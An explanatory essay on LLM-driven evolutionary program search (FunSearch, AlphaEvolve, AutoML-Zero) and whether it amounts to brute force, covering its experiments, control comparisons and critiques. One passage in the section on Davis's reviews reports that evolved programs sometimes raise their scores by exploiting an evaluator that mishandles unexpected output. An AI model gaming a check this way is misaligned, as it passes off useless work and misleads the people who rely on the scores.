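# Whether language models make evolutionary program search more than brute force

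## How program search with a language model works, and what brute force means

Evolutionary program search looks for a computer program that does a task well. It repeatedly varies existing programs, runs and scores each variant automatically, and builds new programs from those that scored well. In recent years researchers have used large language models to write the variants, and some of these searches have found previously unknown mathematical objects. Researchers disagree about why this works. The search may be large-scale trial and error, or the model may contribute knowledge absorbed from human writing and code, in which case the old contrast between blind search and understanding no longer applies.

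Every such loop has a proposer, an evaluator and an archive. The proposer writes new candidate programs. The evaluator is code that runs each candidate and scores it. The archive stores the candidates that ran properly and supplies the programs that the proposer works from next. The proposer can be a language model, but for decades it was something much simpler.

### Genetic programming: random edits and selection

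Genetic programming is evolutionary program search without a language model. It generates new programs by applying random edits from a set written by hand, such as inserting a line, deleting a line, or swapping one number or variable for another. The search starts with a stock of poor or even empty programs and scores them. It then copies one that scored relatively well, applies a random edit to the copy, scores the result and adds it to the stock, and repeats these steps many times. The edits are random, not chosen to improve the program, so all the progress comes from selection. A copy that an edit breaks gets a low score and leaves few or no descendants, while a copy that an edit improves becomes the base for further edits.

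In *AutoML-Zero*, a Google project, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) used the method on a very large scale. They tested whether random edits could produce a complete machine-learning algorithm, one that learns from labelled examples to tell two kinds of small image apart. Programs were built from 65 operations of roughly school level, such as addition, sines and matrix products. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning. Each program had three functions, to set up its memory, make predictions and learn from the errors, and all three started empty. In each cycle the loop removed the oldest program from the population, drew some others at random (usually ten), copied the most accurate of them and changed the copy in one of three ways. It inserted or removed a single instruction, replaced all the instructions of one function with random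 ones, or altered one argument of one instruction.

This takes many attempts, because good programs are very rare when programs are built from such small pieces. For linear regression, which means fitting a straight line to data, the researchers found that one random program in ten million beat a hand-designed reference. For other simple tasks, the figure was as low as one in 10¹². They therefore made scoring fast enough to handle 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on one processor core, and ran their main experiments on 10,000 processes for five days. Real and colleagues later put the total for a single experiment at a trillion programs.

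The experiment also used random search as a control. Random search draws whole programs at random and keeps the best, with no selection along the way. On linear regression, evolution was about five times as efficient as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. On nonlinear data, random search found nothing, while evolution rediscovered a small neural network and the standard procedure for training it. Real and Liang (2020), in a blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*, reported that evolution was up to tens of thousands of times faster. Evolution has this advantage because it can keep a program that predicts slightly better than chance and improve it with further edits, while random search draws each program from scratch.

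In the final test, the best evolved program classified 84.1% of unseen images correctly, against 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer neural network and 77.7% for logistic regression. Its useful parts were techniques that researchers already knew, such as normalised gradients and averaged weights, and Real and Liang wrote that they had yet to evolve a fundamentally new algorithm. AutoML-Zero is still a good baseline because it shows what selection can achieve when the edits use no knowledge of the task, and how much search that takes.

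### The cap set problem and admissible sets

Much of the evidence on language models in evolutionary program search comes from the cap set problem in combinatorics. A cap set is a collection of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to the zero vector. Entries are added modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. Geometrically, no three points in a cap set lie on a line, where a line may leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

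In two dimensions, the nine points form a three-by-three grid. The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are a cap set because no three of them add up to (0,0) modulo 3. No fifth point can be added, because each of the five remaining points completes a line with two of these four. For example, (2,2) completes a line with (0,0) and (1,1), because the three add up to (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3. Four is the maximum size in two dimensions, which a computer can confirm immediately by checking all 512 subsets of the nine points.

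That approach quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, put the size of the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰. Counting all subsets gives an even larger number, 2⁶⁵⁶¹. 3¹⁶⁰⁰ has 764 digits, while a trillion, the number of programs in AutoML-Zero's search, has 13. No conceivable increase in computing power would close that gap.

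Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. They measure this by the capacity, which is the supremum of c_n^(1/n) over all n, where c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. The capacity is at most 2.756. The best lower bounds come from admissible sets, which are used to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. An admissible set is a collection of vectors of length n with entries 0, 1 and 2. Each vector has exactly w non-zero entries, and no two vectors have them in exactly the same places. Any three vectors must also have some position where their values are (0, 1, 2), (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, 2) in some order. An admissible set is full-size, written I(n, w), when it has one vector for every possible choice of w places, so I(15, 10) has 3,003 vectors.

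### The FunSearch loop

Romera-Paredes and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built FunSearch to attack such problems by having a language model propose programs. FunSearch looks for a short program that builds a cap set instead of searching for the cap set directly.

A person first writes the evaluator and a skeleton, the fixed part of the program around the function that the search may change. The skeleton for cap sets is a greedy algorithm that computes a number, called a priority, for every vector. It then adds the vector with the highest priority to the set, removes from consideration every vector that would complete a line with two already chosen, and repeats until no vector is left. The search may change only the priority function, and the researchers' initial version returns 0 for every vector.

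With this trivial starting point all priorities tie, and the skeleton takes tied vectors in dictionary order. In two dimensions it picks (0,0) and (0,1), strikes out (0,2), picks (1,0) and (1,1), and strikes out the rest, which gives the four-point cap set above. In eight dimensions the same rule yields all 256 vectors made up of 0s and 1s. Because the skeleton strikes out invalid vectors, any priority function that runs without error gives a valid cap set, and the search only has to find a better order for the vectors. The function has no access to the set built so far. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* calls it perhaps surprising that such a simple class of programs contains good constructions.

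From there the loop runs without people. It takes two earlier priority functions from the archive and pastes them into a prompt, first the lower-scoring one as priority_v0, then the higher-scoring one as priority_v1. Below them it adds the header of a new function, priority_v2, and the language model continues the text by writing the body. The researchers used two examples so that the model could combine patterns from both. A single example gave worse results, and more than two added little. The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 further trained on code. The researchers did not train it on any of their problems, and they chose a fast model over a slower one that would have written better samples.

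The loop samples four programs from each prompt and passes them to the evaluator. For the cap set problem, each program gets 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory. The evaluator discards programs that crash, exceed these limits or give invalid output, and it scores the others by the size of the cap set they build. The scored programs go into the archive. The evaluator alone judges the programs, so a bad one from the language model wastes only some computing time.

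How the loop chooses its examples matters as much as how the model completes them. The archive is divided into ten populations, called islands, which each begin with a copy of the starting program and develop separately. They are kept separate because a single population can settle on a family of programs that small changes no longer improve. Every four hours, the loop empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

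Both examples in a prompt come from the same island. The loop groups the programs on an island by their scores on the individual test inputs, picks a group, and then picks a program within it. It picks group i, with overall score s_i, with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where the sum runs over all groups on the island and T, the temperature, sets how much the score counts. T starts at 0.1, falls steadily as programs accumulate on the island, and returns to 0.1 after every 30,000. Even at T = 0.1, a group whose score is one point higher is e¹⁰ times as likely to come up, a factor of about 22,000. So the pull towards high scores is very strong, and the islands and their resets do much of the work of keeping some variety.

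Within a group, the loop favours shorter programs. A short program cannot list hundreds of unrelated vectors, so it has to exploit some regularity in the object it builds. One program that FunSearch found is a few lines long and generates an admissible set of more than 200,000 vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that this preference for compact descriptions is the key to how FunSearch handles problems too large for traditional solvers.

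A typical search took about a million samples from the model, and one such search led to a record cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Finding the full-size set I(15, 10) took about two million programs. The researchers estimated that repeating that experiment with an open model would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

FunSearch is genetic programming in the broad sense, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge, but with a language model in place of the random edits. Designing random edits by hand means deciding which operations a good solution is likely to need, which requires knowledge of the problem. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human code what tends to follow what. The researchers also ran the loop with hand-written random edits instead of the model, and the results were worse, though better than they had expected.

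### AlphaEvolve and its open versions

FunSearch is now three years old, and its successor differs in almost every component. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) kept the cycle of proposing, scoring and storing programs, but let the model work on whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. FunSearch had changed one Python function of ten to twenty lines. AlphaEvolve also used two general models, both much stronger than FunSearch's. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick suggestions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer and better ones. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) described this as a division between breadth and depth.

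FunSearch's prompts contained little beyond earlier programs, while AlphaEvolve's can include an explanation of the problem, equations, relevant papers, the scores and output of earlier programs, and plain-English instructions for suggesting improvements. The model writes some of those instructions itself in a separate step, and the loop evolves them alongside the programs. The model usually answers with a set of replacements, each giving a passage of the current program and its new text, so it can change several distant parts of a file in one step.

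With these changes, thousands of samples were enough where FunSearch had used millions. Scoring each sample can then take far more computation. FunSearch needed evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one processor, whereas Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate. For many mathematical problems, this extra computation allowed AlphaEvolve to evolve a program that searches for the object instead of one that builds it directly. The program starts from the best object found so far and runs for a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds. Much conventional numerical search therefore takes place inside the evaluator and is not included in the count of the model's samples.

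People still have to state the problem by writing the evaluator, supplying a first program, marking the parts that the model may change and, often, explaining the goal in words. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts put significant effort over many months into discovering the constraints and scoring rules that steered it towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve became easier to access in 2026, when Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced that it was generally available on Google Cloud.

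The system's code is not public, so outsiders who want to study the parts of such a loop need one they can modify. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a large study of AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, lists several open implementations of the idea. Asankhaya Sharma started OpenEvolve, which can also use a model running on the user's own machine. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, presented a version from the company Sakana AI that aims to need few samples. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced a later open system that did better than both on six of nine problems under matched budgets. The details of the loop evidently affect the results, so the gains may not all come from the language model.

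### What people mean by brute force

"Brute force" refers to at least three different criticisms of these systems, and answering one does not answer the others.

In the strict sense, brute force means exhaustive search, in which a computer tries every candidate. Romera-Paredes and colleagues use the phrase this way when they say that brute force is impractical for cap sets. None of the systems above searches exhaustively, and none could do so for cap sets in eight dimensions. Calling FunSearch brute force in this sense is a mistake, but few critics mean it this way.

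A more interesting charge is that the proposals are blind, meaning that the proposer has no information about which changes are likely to help, and only the score separates good from bad afterwards. AutoML-Zero fits this description closely. It beat random search through selection, and its edits were no better informed at the end of a run than at the beginning. It is much less clear whether a language model's proposals are blind. The model has a prior, a tendency to write some programs more often than others before the evaluator has scored any. This prior certainly favours code that runs and looks like human code. *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, an essay by an academic who works on evolutionary algorithms, goes further and names contextual knowledge about the problem as the main thing the model adds to an otherwise familiar genetic programming system. But a prior that favours tidy code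 does not necessarily favour programs that find good cap sets, and it takes experiments to show whether it does.

No proposer is completely blind, because even random edits are limited to options that a person chose. In AutoML-Zero, for example, people chose the 65 operations, and Real and colleagues concede that their search space still has an implicit bias because it makes some kinds of algorithm hard or impossible to reach.

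Finally, people call a method brute force when it uses a great deal of computing. The number of candidate programs fell from a trillion in AutoML-Zero to about a million in FunSearch and thousands in AlphaEvolve. This drop does not measure the language models' knowledge, because the three systems worked on different problems and the computing time per candidate rose as the number of candidates fell. AutoML-Zero could score a program in a ten-thousandth of a second, and an AlphaEvolve candidate that takes 100 compute-hours to evaluate needs more than a billion times as much. A search may also use a great deal of computing because it needs many guesses, even if they are well chosen.

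The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the proposals are blind, and there are three views. The first is that the search succeeds because the language model carries distilled human insight, in the form of regularities it learned from human code and mathematics. The second is that the loop is still trial and error, and the insight comes from the people who choose the problem and write the skeleton and the evaluator. The third is that search and understanding differ only by degree, so the question should be how much a given proposer's prior shortens the search.

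## The view that the language model brings human knowledge to the search

Programmers seldom change code at random. When they rename a variable, they rename it everywhere, and when they add an argument to a function, they also change the lines that call it. Public code repositories record many such changes. On the first view, a language model trained on this record proposes similar changes, so its proposals draw on human experience even before the evaluator has scored any programs.

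Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Evolution through Large Models*, eighteen months before FunSearch appeared. They described two obstacles that had held genetic programming back: hand-designed edits require expert knowledge for each new problem, and random edits work badly on programs. A slight change to a neural network's weights usually changes its output slightly, whereas changing one symbol in a program can alter everything it does or stop it from running. Human programmers cope with this by making several deliberate changes that depend on one another.

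Lehman and colleagues therefore replaced the random edits with a model trained on diffs. A diff records one change to a file, and programmers store it with a short message about its purpose. The model learned to predict the change from the file and the message. During the search, the loop supplied a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", and the model wrote a matching change. The programs described simulated two-dimensional robots that had to walk. The model had never seen this domain in training, yet the search produced hundreds of thousands of working robot programs. The model mainly contributed knowledge of how people revise Python code, and the search relied on the simulator's scores for the rest.

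Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave similar reasons for using a language model in FunSearch. Earlier researchers had tried to make random edits less dependent on expert choices, for instance by reusing parts of successful programs or by building statistical models of good ones. The FunSearch team judged that it was still hard to design edits that were both effective and general.

Lehman and colleagues acknowledged a limit to this argument. Genetic programming keeps an advantage when the programs sought are far from anything in the model's training data, because random edits can in principle reach any program.

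### Repairing several bugs in one step

Lehman and colleagues checked the claim about coordinated changes with a small repair test. They put up to five bugs into a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. Four of the bugs each misnamed an input variable, and the fifth changed the divisor from two to three. They then tested whether random edits and a diff model with 300 million parameters, tiny by current standards, could each repair the function in a single step.

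The success rate of the random edits fell exponentially with the number of bugs, because one step had to get every repair right by chance. If each repair had a one-in-ten chance, for example, all five together would have a chance of one in 100,000. In 100,000 trials, no random edit repaired all five bugs. The diff model repaired all five, and its success rate dropped only when the fifth bug was added, which was of a different type from the others. A second test, on a quadratic function with some plus signs changed to minus signs, gave similar results.

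The test suits the language model well, because the function computes a textbook quantity and a comment in the code states what it should return. The test also prevents selection from favouring partial repairs, because a function with three of its four variable names repaired still crashes. In most evolutionary searches, a partial improvement raises the score, so random edits can accumulate improvements one at a time, as they did in AutoML-Zero. The control experiment in FunSearch compared a language model with random edits under those conditions, which are more favourable to random edits.

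### Taking the language model out of FunSearch

Romera-Paredes and colleagues kept FunSearch's skeleton and evolutionary loop but replaced the language model with random edits. The task was to find the full-size admissible set I(15, 10), which has 3,003 vectors.

Each edit inserted a new line at a random place in the priority function. The line assigned the result of one operation to a new variable. The procedure drew this operation from a list of six arithmetic operations on two inputs, such as addition and modulo, and about fifteen operations on one, such as taking a logarithm, finding a maximum or reading one entry of an array. The inputs were variables already in the program or random constants. The procedure also deleted each existing operation with probability 0.1. It had a 0.2 probability of swapping an arithmetic operation for another from the list, and the same probability of replacing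 one of the operation's inputs.

The researchers tuned this list of edits so that the search could reproduce some of the best programs that FunSearch had already found. Even knowing those programs, they kept discovering operations and special cases that they had to add by hand. The random edits therefore had help that the language model did not have. The extra work also supports the first view, since the language model made this problem-specific work unnecessary.

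The search with the language model found the full set in two of five runs of about 2.5 million programs each. The researchers let five random runs continue past 50 million programs, about twenty times as many, but all levelled off at least 240 vectors short of the full set. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loop succeeds through volume alone.

A search that falls 240 vectors short still finds up to 2,763, or 92% of the full set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credited this better-than-expected result to the skeleton and the evolutionary loop. So the search could get most of the way to the full set without a language model, at least once people had written a good skeleton and a well-chosen list of edits.

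Two other differences also complicate the comparison. The language model saw two earlier programs in each prompt, while each random edit changed only one. This probably does not explain the result, because the model still found the full set in one run of five with a single program in the prompt. The more serious difference is that none of the edits on the list adds a loop or a condition, so the random runs may have levelled off partly because they could not build certain programs, however long they ran. A language model can write loops and conditions without anyone having planned for them, which lets it produce a wider range of programs, but this need not involve any understanding of admissible sets.

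The same experiment also tested StarCoder, an open language model with 15 billion parameters, which did slightly worse than Codey. Like the random edits, StarCoder found the full set in none of its five runs, but its sets were much larger than theirs and large enough to improve on the best lower bound for the cap set capacity known before FunSearch. With only five runs per proposer, the sizes of the sets and the long plateau of the random runs are better evidence than the number of complete successes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues concluded that the choice of model matters little as long as it has been trained to write code well enough.

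### Hand-written edits in a pursuit game and in trading

A control experiment in *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) gave a more lopsided result. The programs controlled the pursuer and the evader in a game of tag on an open plane, where the pursuer is faster but turns less sharply. The researchers first tried generic random edits that replaced, added or cut pieces of a program's text, and none of the resulting programs ran. They then wrote edits specially for the game, such as replacing one number with another, and allowed them only inside the function that chooses the next move. About half of the programs edited this way ran.

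The programs that the hand-written edits produced hardly differed from one another, however. To measure variety, Dharna and colleagues turned each program's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and divided the space of embeddings into 625 cells. The hand-written edits had filled one cell for each player after 250 rounds, and four for the pursuer and two for the evader after 100,000. Starting from the same programs, the language model GPT-4o wrote players that planned ahead with tree search or predicted the opponent's position with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects.

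The failure of the generic edits is weak evidence, because it shows only that most altered text is not valid Python. AutoML-Zero avoided that problem without a language model by editing whole instructions. The measure of variety also favours a proposer that rewrites entire programs, and it counts how different the code is, not how well it plays. But this view does predict the Kalman filters and tree searches, which are whole algorithms from the human literature. The model wrote them out in one step, while small edits would have had to assemble them piece by piece.

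*ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) reports a case where hand-designed edits beat an ordinary language model. The task was to evolve trading rules for futures contracts, written in a small special-purpose programming language. Rules were scored by their Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's average return with how much the return varies. Each method ran 36 searches of 1,000 evaluations. The hand-designed edits changed parameters, market indicators, comparisons and whole clauses, and the best rules they found scored 1.19 on average on the data that guided selection. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, scored −0.18 without further training.

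The researchers then trained the same model on examples of useful edits and on how much each edit changed a rule's trading behaviour. The trained model scored 1.44 and improved significantly faster during a search than the hand-designed edits did. On later market data not used in the search, it averaged 0.45 against 0.35, though Siper and colleagues do not claim that the difference is significant. Its edits were also less destructive. Among the rules that ran, 9% lost more than one point of score in a single step, compared with 14% for the hand-designed edits.

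The researchers made the training examples by taking good rules, damaging them step by step with the hand-designed edits, and reversing the sequences, so that the model learned to turn a worse rule into a better one. The model thus improved on knowledge that people had first put into the list of edits. The untrained model's failure fits the limit that Lehman and colleagues had described, because a special-purpose trading language is very different from the code such models train on. The model was also small for 2026, at eight billion parameters, and a larger one might have needed less help.

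### Solvers for admissible sets and grid problems

Outperforming random edits is a weak test of a language model, because genetic programming is not the only alternative. For many of these problems, people have spent decades building specialised software that uses no language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch with one such tool, a SAT solver, which takes a list of yes-or-no choices and searches systematically for a combination that satisfies a set of logical conditions.

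An admissible set translates directly into this form, because the only open choice in a full-size set is whether each non-zero entry is 1 or 2. The small set I(9, 5) has 126 vectors with five non-zero entries each, which makes 630 binary choices. I(12, 7) has 5,544 choices, and I(15, 10) has 30,030. For each problem, the researchers ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel, each for at least 50 hours. They also tried adding constraints that an earlier mathematician had worked out by hand to narrow the search. The table shows which full-size sets each method found.

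| | I(9, 5) | I(10, 6) | I(11, 7) | I(12, 7) | I(15, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vectors | 126 | 210 | 330 | 792 | 3,003 |
| SAT solver | yes | no | no | no | no |
| FunSearch | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SAT solver with hand-written constraints | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| FunSearch restricted to symmetric sets | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

FunSearch clearly reaches larger sets than the solver, but the language model may not be the reason. The solver has to choose every entry of every vector, so its task grows with the set, while FunSearch only has to find a short priority function. Random edits share this advantage, and they came within a few hundred vectors of I(15, 10). The comparison in the last column is also unequal, because the researchers gave the symmetry restriction to FunSearch but not to the solver. The solver's failure is therefore good evidence that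 searching among programs helps, but only indirect evidence that the model's knowledge does.

Exact solvers do better than FunSearch on smaller problems. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) applied their own version of FunSearch to placing as many points as possible on an n-by-n grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. SAT solvers can find the exact maximum for grids up to about 32 by 32. In its basic form, FunSearch found 26 points on the 16-by-16 grid, where the maximum is 28, and 46 on the 32-by-32 grid, where the maximum is 56. On the 64-by-64 grid, which is too large for exact solvers, FunSearch's best result was 96 points. PatternBoost, which generates point sets instead of programs, had reached 110, but it started from sets of 108 points that other methods had found without a language model, and it used much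 more computing.

### Solvers for AlphaEvolve's geometric records

Several of AlphaEvolve's best-known results are for packing problems, which suit another kind of standard software. One task is to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the best known value before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.63586, a gain of less than 0.1%, and ShinkaEvolve later reached 2.63598.

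The whole problem can be written as a short list of formulas. Each circle has two coordinates and a radius, which makes 78 unknowns. Every circle must stay inside the square, and for each of the 325 pairs, the distance between the centres must be at least the sum of the radii. A nonlinear optimization solver takes such formulas as input and searches for the best values with general numerical methods, so nobody has to write or evolve a program for the task.

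In 2026, researchers began to try off-the-shelf solvers on AlphaEvolve's problems. *HeurEvo* (2026) describes work by Berthold and colleagues that did this for circle packing, hexagon packing and the spacing of points. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems: New Models and Improved Solutions* (2026) examines how far such solvers can match or surpass the evolved algorithms. If a solver finds the same packing from a direct statement of the problem, the record is not evidence that the search needed a language model's knowledge.

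The evolved programs support the same conclusion. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that on one class of problems they often checked a few small cases separately and then ran an optimization procedure. The model had written a numerical optimizer for the task, although a good general one already existed. AlphaEvolve still set these records first, and it handled many different problems without a specialist to formulate each as a set of equations. This is a practical advantage, but more a matter of convenience than of insight.

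### Tuning algorithms against language-model agents

A similar comparison comes from machine learning, where people who train a neural network must first choose settings such as its depth and how fast it learns. Classical tuning algorithms choose these settings from the results of earlier trials, without using any information about what the settings mean. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared several of these algorithms with language-model agents on *autoresearch*, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an agent tries to improve the training code of a small language model. Each method had three runs and 24 hours of training time, in five-minute trials. The score was the number of bits the trained model needed to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better, and every method started at about 0.991.

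When the researchers confined the agent to 14 numerical and categorical settings, it reached 0.9904 with the model Qwen3.5-27B (lower is better). That was hardly better than the starting point and worse than random search, which reached 0.9873. The best classical algorithm reached 0.9768. The agent did much better when it could rewrite the training code, reaching 0.9814 with the same model and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from early 2026. The Opus result ties with the best classical algorithm, because each had only three runs, with a typical spread of 0.002 to 0.003 between them.

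A hybrid of a classical algorithm and a language model beat either one alone. Ferreira and colleagues let the classical algorithm, CMA-ES, propose the settings and let a language model override it in 30% of the trials. With Opus 4.6, this hybrid reached 0.9739, the best average in the study. In one override, the model changed CMA-ES's proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 to 64 and 131,072, which are powers of two and suit the hardware better. It also chose an attention pattern that saves memory. CMA-ES has no way to get this kind of technical knowledge from a score. But when Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the choices, the result worsened to 0.9902, well behind CMA-ES alone.

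An apparent head start can also come from a starting configuration that a person chose rather than from the model. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, studied an agent that tuned standard classifiers on eight tabular datasets. The agent's first result was 88.7% accuracy, against 83.7% for random search, but it came from a default configuration that a person had chosen and that the loop scored before calling the model. The model's proposals then added 0.40 percentage points to the accuracy the agent was optimizing and nothing on held-out data. When Rodrigues and colleagues gave random search the same default, the agent's lead disappeared within five trials.

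These tuning studies do not test evolutionary program search directly, and Ferreira and colleagues used a single task. The studies suggest that a model's knowledge helps little when the search is limited to a short, fixed list of settings, where a careful record of past results helps more. When the search can change the code itself, there are too many possible changes to list, and the gap between the language model and the classical algorithms narrows or closes.

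### Mathematical insight or fluent code

The evidence that the proposer's knowledge matters does not show which kind of knowledge matters. If the search depended on mathematical insight, models with more of it should find better objects. Ellenberg and colleagues ran their version of FunSearch with seven language models on three problems, eight times each, and found little correlation between a model's price and its results. On cap sets in eight dimensions, GPT-4o averaged 388 vectors at $20 a run, and Mistral Tiny averaged 387 at $0.80. GPT-4o had the best average on the isosceles problem but one of the worst on a problem about the spacing of prime numbers.

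On the cap set problem, no run got beyond 448 vectors, against FunSearch's record of 512. The program that set the record had been public for more than a year, so some of the seven models may have seen it in training, but if they had learned the construction, the search did not reproduce it.

Price is only a rough guide to ability, and the budget for these short runs bought far fewer programs than the million sampled in a typical FunSearch search. All seven models also date from early 2025 or before. The comparison therefore gives reason to doubt that mathematical ability mattered in FunSearch, but it cannot rule out that such ability matters for the much stronger models of late 2026.

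Ellenberg and colleagues mention a smaller experiment that separates familiarity from difficulty. They asked FunSearch for a function that decides whether a number is prime. The prompt printed in their appendix asks for a function that returns 1 if a number belongs in a set, without mentioning primes, and the evaluator rewards agreement with the primes. The search often found a correct program in the first generation. It had much more trouble when the researchers changed the target to numbers that are five less than a prime, although a programmer need only add five to the input to turn one function into the other. Human code contains many primality tests but hardly any shifted versions, so a model asked for an unspecified test on whole numbers is likely to write a primality test.

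Human knowledge acts here as a prior. It greatly shortens the search when the answer resembles something people often write, and it helps much less when the answer is equally simple but unusual. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model in FunSearch made little use of context about the problem, and they describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". They also attribute part of FunSearch's preference for symmetric solutions to the model's tendency to write code like people's.

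The first view is right that the proposals are not blind. The model is needed most when the answer is a program whose form is open-ended, in a widely used language, and nobody can list the useful operations beforehand. There is little need for it when a problem reduces to a short list of numbers or a manageable number of yes-or-no choices, because solvers and tuners already handle those well. In FunSearch, the model's ability to write working code explains most of the experimental results, and there is no clear sign of insight into cap sets. In control and machine learning, the models also contributed expert knowledge, such as Kalman filters and hardware-friendly batch sizes, but experts had already written that knowledge down.

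## The view that it is still trial and error and people supply the insight

If the model in FunSearch mostly contributed working code, the ideas behind its records must have come from elsewhere, and on the second view they came from people. People picked a problem whose solutions a computer can check, decided what form a solution should take, wrote the evaluator and often told the model what to try. The loop then generated and tested candidates until one scored well. A better proposer makes this guessing more efficient, but the understanding still comes from the people who set up the search.

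The FunSearch team's own account partly supports this view. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied, valid programs, and write that its suggestions improve only marginally on programs already in the archive and that new knowledge results when the evolutionary loop builds on these suggestions. They also write that a problem needs a fast evaluator, a score that reflects partial progress, and a skeleton with one isolated part left to evolve. Theorem proving is out of scope because it is unclear how to score a half-finished proof. Someone therefore has to find a problem that meets these conditions or restate one so that it does.

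### Davis's reviews of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that the prompt in FunSearch shows the model earlier priority functions but not the skeleton that uses them. He concluded that anything the model had learned about cap sets or greedy algorithms was irrelevant. If an AI with superhuman mathematical ability replaced the model, it could name an excellent priority function if asked, but it would never be asked, so the ability would go unused.

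This argument shows that FunSearch gave mathematical knowledge little chance to help, but figures in the same review suggest that the proposals were not blind. In the best run on the admissible set I(15, 10), the starting function fell 1,161 vectors short of the full set. After 840 calls to the model the gap was 468, after 88,548 calls it was 75, and after about 1.7 million it was zero. The random edits needed more than a million variants to come within 800 vectors of the full set. The model's knowledge, whatever it was, helped a great deal in the first thousand proposals. The argument also applies less well to AlphaEvolve, whose prompts can explain the problem in words.

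Davis and the FunSearch team disagree about which part of the work is hard. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the skeleton leaves FunSearch the part that is "usually the hardest to come up with". Davis thinks a good new skeleton is much harder to devise than a good priority function, and that this is why people don't let the model change it.

They do agree that one human step was important. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, studied a program that FunSearch had found and noticed that it relied on a symmetry nobody had recognized. The team then restricted the search to symmetric sets and got better results. Davis gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for this. That seems too much, since the search had produced the program in which Ellenberg saw the symmetry, but it did take a person to notice the symmetry and use it to improve the search space.

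Davis was more impressed by AlphaEvolve. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) praised the range of problems on which it had improved the best known result, and called the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable. Davis's main objection was now that Google DeepMind had left out important information. The team had tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched or beat the best known result on about three quarters of them and beat it on 13, but the team published the statements of only those 13. They also didn't report how much human time each result took, how many attempts with different settings came before it, or how much computing those attempts used. AlphaEvolve has many settings, and Davis noted that finding the right ones may take an unknown amount of experience and experiment. Davis also doubted the importance of the matrix-multiplication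 and sphere-arrangement records, and judged the range of suitable problems "remarkably narrow" even within mathematical AI.

Later work answered some of these questions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* covers 67 problems, including failures, and reports that preparation usually took no more than a few hours per problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that expert users spent many months, but the two figures probably measure different things. A practised user can write an evaluator in an afternoon, whereas finding out which version of a problem AlphaEvolve can make progress on takes much longer. The same study found that the obvious way to state a goal often does not work. Programs also sometimes raise their scores without producing anything useful, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandles. A person then has to notice the error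 and fix the evaluator.

### FunSearch as enumerative search

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, state the view in philosophical terms. They use "brute force" more broadly than the FunSearch team does, to mean any refinement of a procedure that generates candidates one after another and tests each. This class includes SAT solvers and automatic theorem provers. Dean and Naibo also put FunSearch in it, because FunSearch generates and checks potential solutions, goes through far more of them than a person could survey, and uses a general method with nothing specific to cap sets.

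They connect this to the kind of statement that such a search can settle. Producing a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions proves that one exists. But no list of examples, however long, can prove the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look for objects, and an object can prove only certain claims, which explains much of the narrowness that Davis complained about.

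But the classification does not depend on how good the guesses are. A system would still generate and test even if every proposal drew on deep knowledge of the problem. Dean and Naibo note that FunSearch needed only about 2.5 million rounds, compared with the 2⁶⁵⁶¹ sets of vectors in eight dimensions, and that one might therefore want to say that the model had "understood" something about cap sets. They reject this description because the training data apparently had nothing to do with cap sets and the learning algorithm was completely general.

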